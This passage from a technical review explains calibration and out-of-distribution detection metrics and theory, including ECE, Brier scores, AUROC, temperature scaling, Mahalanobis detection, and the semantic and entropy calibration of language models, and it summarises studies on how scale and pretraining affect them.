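# Do calibration and out-of-distribution detection improve with scale and pretraining?

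## What calibration and out-of-distribution detection measure

Calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection help people decide when to rely on a machine-learning model's output. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. OOD detection means flagging inputs unlike the model's reference data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and household objects. A hospital might use calibrated confidence to choose which automated diagnoses a doctor should check, and OOD detection to catch scans from a type of machine absent from the training data.

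Since about 2016, researchers have developed many dedicated uncertainty methods, which are added to a model to improve its confidence estimates or its OOD detection. Over the same years, models grew, and so did the general datasets on which developers pretrain them before adapting them to particular tasks. Several studies report that both abilities improved over this period. If larger pretrained models have better confidence estimates anyway, there may be less need for dedicated uncertainty research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that safety researchers in general should put less effort into problems that scaling is likely to solve. Whether calibration and OOD detection are among those problems depends heavily on the choice of score, because the common scores can move in opposite directions on the same set of answers.

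### Scores for calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition. A classifier returns a predicted label $\hat Y$ and a confidence $\hat P$, and its calibration is perfect when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test set allows an exact check, since confidence is continuous and few predictions share the same value. The usual workaround is to sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width) and to compare, within each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

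$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root afterwards, so that a few large gaps weigh more than many small ones. With $C$ for confidence,

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[(\mathbb{P}(Y = \hat Y \mid C = c) - c)^2\bigr]}.$$

The choice of bins affects both numbers, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in a wide bin cancel out. Partly for this reason, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) uses adaptive bins of 100 predictions instead of bins of equal width.

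The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. In its simplest form it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in answer $i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A version for many classes averages the same squared difference over the probabilities of all the classes. Ren and colleagues write out why the score is not a pure measure of calibration. If $a(c)$ is the share of right answers among those given at confidence $c$, then

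$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(c)(1-a(c))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement term}}.$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A more accurate model can therefore have a better Brier score without being better calibrated, which complicates comparisons between models of unequal accuracy.

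If a model gives ten answers, each at 80% confidence, and six are right, all ten fall into one bin with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.60, so the ECE is 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, and the mean over the ten is 0.28. The calibration term accounts for $(0.6-0.8)^2 = 0.04$ of this, or a seventh of the score, and the refinement term accounts for the other $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

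### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Those ten confidences are no help to someone who has time to check four answers and wants to pick the wrong ones. That job requires discrimination: how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For right and wrong answers with scores $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$,

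$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(S_{\text{right}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(S_{\text{right}} = S_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores 50% on average. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) chose this measure in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* because accuracy is misleading when one kind of case is rare. If a model errs 2% of the time, an error detector that never flags an error is 98% accurate.

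In the example, every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 50%. Two changes to the confidences, with the same six answers right, show how much the scores can differ.

| Confidence given | ECE | RMS error | Brier score (calibration + refinement) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 (0.04 + 0.24) | 50% |
| All ten at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 (0 + 0.24) | 50% |
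| The six right at 90%, the four wrong at 80% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.262 (0.262 + 0) | 100% |

Lowering every confidence to 60% makes calibration perfect, but the ranking still can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Raising only the six right answers to 90% makes the ranking perfect, since a threshold at 85% now separates the two groups. However, the ECE nearly doubles, because all the answers still at 80% are wrong. The Brier score improves slightly from the original 0.28.

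Temperature scaling, a dedicated method from the paper by Guo and colleagues, performs the kind of repair in the second row. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number $T$ first, so that the new confidence is

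$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities towards equality, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. An engineer picks the value that gives the best likelihood on labelled data held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second. If each question in the example had two options, a $T$ of about 3.4 would turn 80% into 60%. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. With two classes, the ranking of answers by confidence does not change either, so temperature scaling can correct overconfidence without improving discrimination. The method assumes that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also uses it when comparing models, to remove each model's general over- or underconfidence, which can otherwise hide the trends between models.

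### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated two problems side by side: whether a classifier is about to make an error, and whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their detector for both problems was the maximum softmax probability, the probability that the classifier assigns to its top class:

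$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k\, p(y = k \mid x).$$

Inputs that score below a threshold count as suspect. AUROC again summarises performance, but each pair in OOD detection contains a familiar and an unfamiliar input, rather than the right and wrong answers used in error detection. An AUROC of 90% may therefore measure different things in two papers.

One of their tests fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier assigned its top digit an average probability of 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was nevertheless 90%, because real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities. Softmax probabilities can therefore be poor measures of confidence but still useful for ranking inputs, and the 2021 survey still described the detector that uses them as a baseline that is not easy to beat.

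It has a known weakness. A softmax classifier can assign high probability to any input far from the boundary between its classes, whether or not any training data lie nearby. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore turned to the network's features, the numbers $f(x)$ that it computes just before the final layer. They took the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of the training features for each class $c$, estimated one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and scored a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

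$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix describes how much the reference features vary in each direction. Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix to give more weight to deviations in directions where the features vary little. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, it outperformed both Euclidean distance and maximum softmax probability. It also doesn't require retraining the classifier.

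Their main example used a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 89.9% and the Mahalanobis score 93.9%. Adjusting the input slightly and combining features from several layers raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 99.1%. The differences were larger when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. Maximum softmax probability then detected only 32% of the house numbers, so a detector with an AUROC of about 90% can still miss two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%, and the refined version 96%.

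House numbers are an easy case because they are far-OOD data, which plainly differ from the reference data. Near-OOD data closely resemble it. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite, counts images as near-OOD if they differ from the reference only in what they depict, and as far-OOD if they also differ obviously in style or domain. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The curators removed 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes.

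Near-OOD inputs are much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs. According to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), several methods at the time reached an AUROC close to 99% on CIFAR-100 against house numbers, while the best result on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was around 85%. On near-OOD genetic sequences, the best was 66%. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) records a 10.9% drop in the Mahalanobis score's performance from the far test to the near test. The same pattern appears in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper articles, and its softmax probabilities distinguished words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but words in weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire, with only 61%.

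The average score over near and far tests can therefore be fairly high even when a detector misses the hard cases. Benchmarks also draw the line between near and far differently. For ImageNet, a dataset of a thousand varied classes, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows splits based on how hard the images are to detect rather than strictly on how similar their content is, so near-OOD scores on ImageNet are low partly because the near images were chosen to be hard. For pretrained models, "unfamiliar" is also ambiguous, because it means outside the reference data for the task, and a model may well have been trained on similar images during pretraining.

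### Three separate abilities

Calibration, discrimination and OOD detection are three different abilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. The ten-answer example shows how calibration differs from discrimination. OOD detection differs from both because an unfamiliar input need not produce an error. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted product reviews as out-of-distribution for a classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, although those labels apply equally well to product reviews. A familiar input can also produce an error, for example when a photograph from the usual source is blurred or its subject is ambiguous, and a perfect OOD detector would not flag it.

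Good calibration on familiar data also does not guarantee sensible confidence elsewhere, because calibration is defined for one distribution of inputs and labels. If a CIFAR-10 classifier is given an image of a house number, every available label is wrong, but the top softmax probability over ten classes cannot fall below 10%. The Mahalanobis score can detect OOD inputs without using the classifier's confidence. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class-by-class score with a single marginal one, found that it worked as well as the original, and concluded that the score does not depend on prediction confidence. In their recent review, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) also separate the two subjects, placing calibration in the chapter on uncertainty and OOD detection in the chapter on distribution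 shift.

### Larger networks and overconfidence in 2017

Early evidence suggested that larger networks were worse calibrated. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks typically produce well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes, but Guo and colleagues reported "with great surprise" that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, they compared LeNet-5, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet), then a state-of-the-art type of image classifier. The ResNet had a much lower error rate (27.8% against 44.9%) but a higher ECE (16.5% against 4.9%), and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

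Comparing two such different networks cannot isolate the effect of size, so Guo and colleagues also varied a ResNet's depth at fixed width and its width at fixed depth. ECE grew substantially in both series, even as classification error tended to fall. Other common practices of the period, including batch normalisation (a rescaling of signals inside the network) and weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), were also associated with worse calibration. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality, and the effect varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 4.6% for the ResNet and 3.0% for LeNet-5.

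Their explanation starts from the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce that loss further only by raising its confidence. It then becomes more confident on test images too, where it is right less often. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network's probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the large ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, lower than the 2.0% that LeNet-5 reached with the same treatment. Most of the larger network's miscalibration was uniform overconfidence, which temperature scaling corrects with a single number.

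Later findings that scale helps were therefore a surprise, starting with Hendrycks and colleagues' report that pretraining cut RMS calibration error by more than half on three image datasets. But the 2017 experiments tested scale only in a narrow sense. As the networks grew deeper or wider, the training set stayed at 45,000 small images, few enough for a large network to fit almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues did include two networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to recognise bird species and car models, with ECEs of 9.2% and 4.3%. They trained no networks from scratch on the same bird and car data, so we cannot tell from those figures whether pretraining helped.

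## Why prediction training should produce calibration, and where the argument stops

The overconfident image classifiers of 2017 minimised log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Language models minimise the same loss in pretraining, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) in human text as the label. In principle, this loss favours calibrated predictions. Recent theory explains when it produces them in practice and why the 2017 networks were an exception. In this theory, scale matters less than one might expect.

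### The proper-loss argument

Log loss is a proper scoring rule: if an event has probability $v^*$, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is $v^*$. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is also proper. The earlier ten answers at 80% confidence, of which six are right, have an average log loss of 0.778 (with natural logarithms). Lowering every confidence to 60% reduces it to 0.673, and no other single value gives a lower loss. A predictor miscalibrated in this way can therefore lower its loss by replacing 80% with 60% wherever it occurs, without learning anything new about the questions.

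Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turn this into an equivalence for yes-or-no labels. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that the label $y$ is 1, and let $\ell$ be a strictly proper loss, one for which the true probability is the only best forecast. Then $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

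for every function $\kappa$ that maps one probability to another. The proof is short. If $f$ is calibrated, the event happens with frequency $v$ among the cases where $f$ predicts $v$, so replacing $v$ with anything else can't help. If $f$ is not calibrated, let $\kappa(v)$ be the actual frequency among those cases. This lowers the loss wherever the frequency differs from $v$.

Minimising a proper loss does not always give calibration, although the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, claims that it does for logistic regression. The best predictor within a limited family may still be miscalibrated, because the correction it needs may lie outside the family. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input variable, $x$. Half of the cases have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where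 the two ranges overlap, both labels are equally likely, so the right prediction is 50%. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss rises steadily across the overlap, reaching about 81% at the right-hand edge, where the true probability is still 50%. A constant prediction of 50% belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher.

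### The condition for approximate calibration

No real network is perfectly calibrated, and none can apply every conceivable correction to its own outputs. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual corrections. For squared error, the adjustment $\kappa(v)-v$ must be 1-Lipschitz: if two predictions differ by 0.05, their adjustments can differ by at most 0.05. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in loss that such a correction $\kappa \in K$ can achieve:

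$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))^2] - \inf_{\kappa \in K} \mathbb{E}[(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2].$$

They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error, which avoids the bins of ECE. It is the largest correlation between the prediction's error and any 1-Lipschitz function $\eta$ of the prediction with values between −1 and 1:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))].$$

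Their main theorem ties the two quantities together for any predictor and any distribution of data:

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f).$$

Calibration is therefore good exactly when the gap is small. In the ten-answer example, the best correction lowers the squared error from 0.28 to 0.24, so the gap is 0.04. This equals the square of the smooth calibration error, which is 0.2. The square weakens the guarantee, because being sure of a calibration error below 0.01 requires ruling out any correction that lowers the loss by more than 0.0001.

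For log loss, the corrections act on the logit $t = \ln(v/(1-v))$ instead of the probability. They must again be 1-Lipschitz and can move a logit by at most 4. The matching calibration error on logits, smCE*, is never smaller than smCE, and the bounds become $2\,\text{smCE*}^2 \le \text{pGap*} \le 4\,\text{smCE*}$. Temperature scaling is a correction of this type as long as it moves no logit by more than 4. When it lowers the loss on fresh data, as it did for the 2017 networks, this shows that the network had a post-processing gap.

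The condition is much weaker than requiring the best possible predictor. A model whose probabilities are far from the true ones still has no gap if no simple function of its output would lower the loss.

### When networks meet the condition

The main intuition for why training would close the gap is that a deep network can correct its own output with a few extra layers. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should already have produced it. Logistic regression has no such layers, so it can fail even on a simple example.

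Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised training procedure. Suppose that training finds the predictor that minimises the sum of squared error and $\lambda$ times the predictor's complexity, and that applying a correction keeps the predictor within the family and raises its complexity by at most 1. Any correction that lowered the squared error by more than $\lambda$ would then lower the sum, so the trained predictor would already include it. The remaining gap is therefore at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Whether ordinary network training works this way is an open question, and Błasiok and colleagues present the link as a heuristic.

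Calibration on new data also requires that no simple correction would lower the loss on new data (the test loss), while training only minimises the loss on the training examples. The 2017 image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss fell below their test loss. Models trained on massive datasets see so many examples, often only once each, that lowering the training loss effectively lowers the test loss too. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why the 2017 classifiers were overconfident and later models are better calibrated.

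On this account, scale improves calibration mainly by providing more data and enough depth to represent corrections. Adding parameters without adding data can worsen calibration, which fits the 2017 experiments. The theorem contains no term for model size and does not imply that calibration error keeps falling as models grow.

### From tokens to the meaning of answers

For a multiple-choice question, a language model's next token can be the whole answer, so calibration over tokens is calibration over answers. But a model asked an open-ended question, such as what the capital of France is, might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* whether training on tokens nevertheless calibrates a model over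 meanings.

They define a function $B_x$ that sorts each possible response to a question $x$ into a class of equivalent answers. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing response $z$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The most probable class $k^*$ counts as the model's answer, and $\pi_x(k^*)$ is its semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, with $y$ as the reference answer,

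$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(B_x(y)=k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*)=c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

In practice, confidence is the share of sampled responses that give the most common answer. If 35 of 50 responses to a question mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, its most common answers should be right for 70% of the questions at that confidence level. The model doesn't have to output a confidence. This definition evaluates the most common answer, which is often more accurate than a single sampled response.

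Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%. The model could lower its loss with a simple correction, reducing the probability of every response that gives that answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

However, a language model has to make the correction one token at a time. Let $g_i$ be the probability, after the first $i$ tokens, that the finished response will fall in the top class. To multiply the weight of every response in that class by $e^{\tau}$, the model has to adjust each next-token probability as follows:

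$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

Lowering the confidence in Paris from 70% to 60% takes a factor $e^\tau$ of about 0.64. This multiplies the weight on an opening token "Paris" by 0.64, on "Rome" by 1, and on "It", which leads to Paris in 70% of its continuations, by 0.75. To make these adjustments, the model has to predict its own eventual answer from the first token onwards, but it does not have to predict which answer is correct.

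Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect semantic calibration when a model can easily predict its own distribution over answer classes before it writes. Only the equivalence between calibration and the absence of useful corrections is fully proved. They assume, with only partial support, that pretraining exploits any correction that is easy to learn. They show that a small circuit can compute the correction from the values $g_i$, but not that training will find that circuit.

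### Three predictions

The mechanism predicts that base models are semantically calibrated when they answer directly, because for many questions the likely answers are easy to anticipate.

The argument from prediction training does not assure calibration after reinforcement learning, which does not minimise a proper loss. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that the usual reward for a correct answer does not depend on confidence. If a model gives answer $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and that answer is right with probability $a_k$, the expected reward is $\sum_k \pi_k a_k$. This sum is largest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right should then appear in 100% of the samples, whereas log loss is lowest when it appears in 60%.

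The mechanism should also fail under chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes intermediate steps before it answers. On a hard math problem, the model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps, so it cannot make the required adjustment to its first tokens.

Parts of these predictions had appeared in earlier work, as Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is a common explanation and a larger test.

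### Tests on open models

The test covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. The models, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They answered questions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school problems) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level problems), and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses per question, used up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. For factual questions, another language model grouped responses with the same meaning.

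Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. For example, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 on OpenMathInstruct. When these models reasoned before answering, their errors rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. The post-trained versions had errors from about 0.10 to 0.95, depending on response style.

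Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Because the errors go in both directions, a fixed rule such as "lower every confidence" would not correct them.

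One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. It used the base model Mistral-7B, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a third version made by training the second further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning applies log loss to example responses, whereas DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and does not use a proper loss. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from a single line of models.

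Other evidence on supervised fine-tuning is less favourable. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning in every open model they examined. Nakkiran and colleagues first blamed reinforcement learning for the damage to calibration, but in their abstract for ICLR 2026 they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. Some damage from supervised fine-tuning is consistent with the theory, because the training examples may differ from the test questions. But then a proper loss alone is not enough to preserve calibration. The measurements on released assistants later in this report bear on the size of the damage.

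Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause more directly. They trained a small adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the GSM8K question alone. They did this for three response styles, which gave 15 cases. Calibration error tended to be low where the adapter predicted the distribution well. Most of the bad cases involved chain-of-thought reasoning, but one was the smallest model answering in full sentences. This is a correlation across 15 points, many of which differ in response style, so something else about reasoning could account for part of it.

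Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers seldom publish training details. Among base models that answered directly, they found no visible correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were mostly well calibrated, and with errors already around 0.02 or 0.03, there was little left for scale to improve. On multiple-choice tests, however, several studies found better calibration in larger base models.

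The finding also depends on what counts as confidence. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha et al., 2026) measured uncertainty over embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and found current language models systematically overconfident. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) found that a single temperature improved semantic calibration. A large gain of this kind in a post-trained model would not count against the mechanism, but in a base model that answers directly it would, because it would mean that pretraining had missed one of the simplest corrections.

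### Errors that accumulate over long texts

Errors have little time to build up in a short answer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies a form of calibration for long generations and finds that scale helps much less than one might hope.

They compare two averages. The entropy of a model $\hat p$ is the average of $-\log \hat p$ over text that the model itself generates, and measures how uncertain the model is as it writes. Its log loss is the same average over human text. A model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal:

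$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y)\bigr],$$

where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. Too much entropy goes with incoherent text, and too little with repetitive text.

A model is trained to predict each token from the human text before it, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. A slightly odd token makes the context less familiar, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors accumulate. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier bound on this effect. If a model's divergence from human text is $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ can differ from its log loss by as much as $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. The bound grows with $t$, so a small error per token can become a large one after a thousand tokens.

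To see whether more data would solve this, Cao and colleagues analyse a deliberately simple model. It sees $m$ tokens in training, drawn independently from a distribution in which the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It then generates familiar tokens until it happens to produce one that it saw exactly once in training. From then on it is "derailed" and generates from a high-entropy distribution. The rate at which entropy grows is proportional to the chance of producing such a token, and for large $m$ and an unlimited vocabulary with $\alpha > 1$, this chance is

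$$C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1},$$

where $C_\alpha$ depends only on $\alpha$. A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Tokens seen about once have a probability of about $1/m$, which puts them at ranks around $m^{1/\alpha}$. There are on the order of $m^{1/\alpha}$ of them, so their total probability is about $m^{1/\alpha} \times 1/m$. As the dataset grows, tokens that used to be rare become familiar, but new rare ones from the tail take their place.

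When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and extra data barely reduces the error. Cao and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at 0.918 for Wikipedia text, 1.114 for stories and about 1.5 for code. These values imply an exponent of about −0.10 for stories, so reducing the error tenfold would take $10^{10}$ times as much data. For code, the exponent is about −0.33, so the same reduction would take about a thousand times as much data.

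They then measured real base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages from each dataset for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the generations grew longer, while log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The table gives the approximate exponents that relate calibration error to model size.

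| Base models | Wikipedia text and stories | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Llama 2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | −0.35 |

In the newer families, going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters roughly halves the error on text (an exponent of −0.13) and removes more than four fifths of the error on code (an exponent of −0.35). Scale therefore helps, but slowly for ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in the training data explain the difference between older and newer families, but most developers have not published the details needed to check.

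The agreement with the simple model is encouraging but not strong evidence for it. Three datasets give only a few values of $\alpha$. The theory concerns the amount of data, but the experiment varied the number of parameters, so the comparison assumes that the two grow in proportion. The simple model also treats tokens as independent, and applying it to real text requires assuming that ideas have the same heavy-tailed distribution as words.

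Large models nevertheless write long, coherent texts in everyday use, because developers and users intervene. Lowering the sampling temperature reduces entropy, and so does instruction tuning, after which the largest models can have too little of it. Both raise the log loss on human text, which means that the model covers less of the variety in what people write. Cao and colleagues prove that this cost is avoidable in principle. Their procedure reduces the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to high-entropy continuations:

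$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl\{(1+\beta_t)\log \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \beta_t\, H(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\bigr\}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the rest of the text, and training sets the weight $\beta_t$ for each position. If other models can predict $H$ accurately, the procedure brings entropy close to log loss without raising the log loss. The procedure is currently impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

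This result fits the proper-loss argument better than it first appears. A temperature applied to whole texts, rather than to each token, could also correct entropy without raising log loss. But computing it requires a sum over every possible text, so a model trained token by token has no easy way to learn the correction. By contrast, a model can adjust its confidence in a short factual answer if it can predict which answer it is about to give. That difference may explain why pretraining calibrates short answers well and long texts poorly.

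### Unfamiliar data, discrimination and OOD detection

All of these guarantees concern a particular distribution of data. The theory of semantic calibration applies only if the model trained on the same distribution that the test uses. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so broad that a base model may behave as if it had trained on a typical set of trivia or mathematics questions. To be calibrated on several such sets, the model must also be able to tell them apart. They expect that calibration may fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions, because the correct answers there differ from what people often write. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any miscalibrated result can be attributed to unfamiliar data unless someone decides in advance which datasets count as familiar.

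The argument also doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Once all ten confidences in the earlier example are at 60%, no post-processing gap remains, and simple corrections can't improve the ranking because they use only the confidence, which is the same for every question. Log loss rewards a model for separating easy questions from hard ones, so better training may well improve discrimination. The amount of improvement depends on what the model learns about the questions, and the calibration theorems don't guarantee that it learns any minimum amount.

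The theory gives even less reason to expect good OOD detection, because inputs that never occur in the reference distribution add nothing to the expected loss. Two networks can make identical predictions on every familiar input and still assign completely different confidences to an unfamiliar one. A separate argument, discussed later, is that even a perfectly calibrated classifier's output is the wrong tool for OOD detection, because it estimates which class an input belongs to and not whether the input is familiar.

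## Experiments that compare pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch

The most direct test of pretraining is to train the same network twice on the same task, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2019 for both calibration and OOD detection. Later studies used larger networks and harder outliers, but few changed only the starting weights. In several, the pretraining data also contained the classes that were meant to be out-of-distribution.

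### The 2019 experiments on small images

The 2019 experiments responded to a claim that pretraining was hardly needed. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained object detectors from scratch on COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. Given enough training time, these detectors were as good as pretrained ones, even with only a tenth of the data. They concluded that pretraining on ImageNet only speeds up convergence. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for accuracy, but suspected that pretraining improves robustness and uncertainty estimates, which the earlier tests had not measured.

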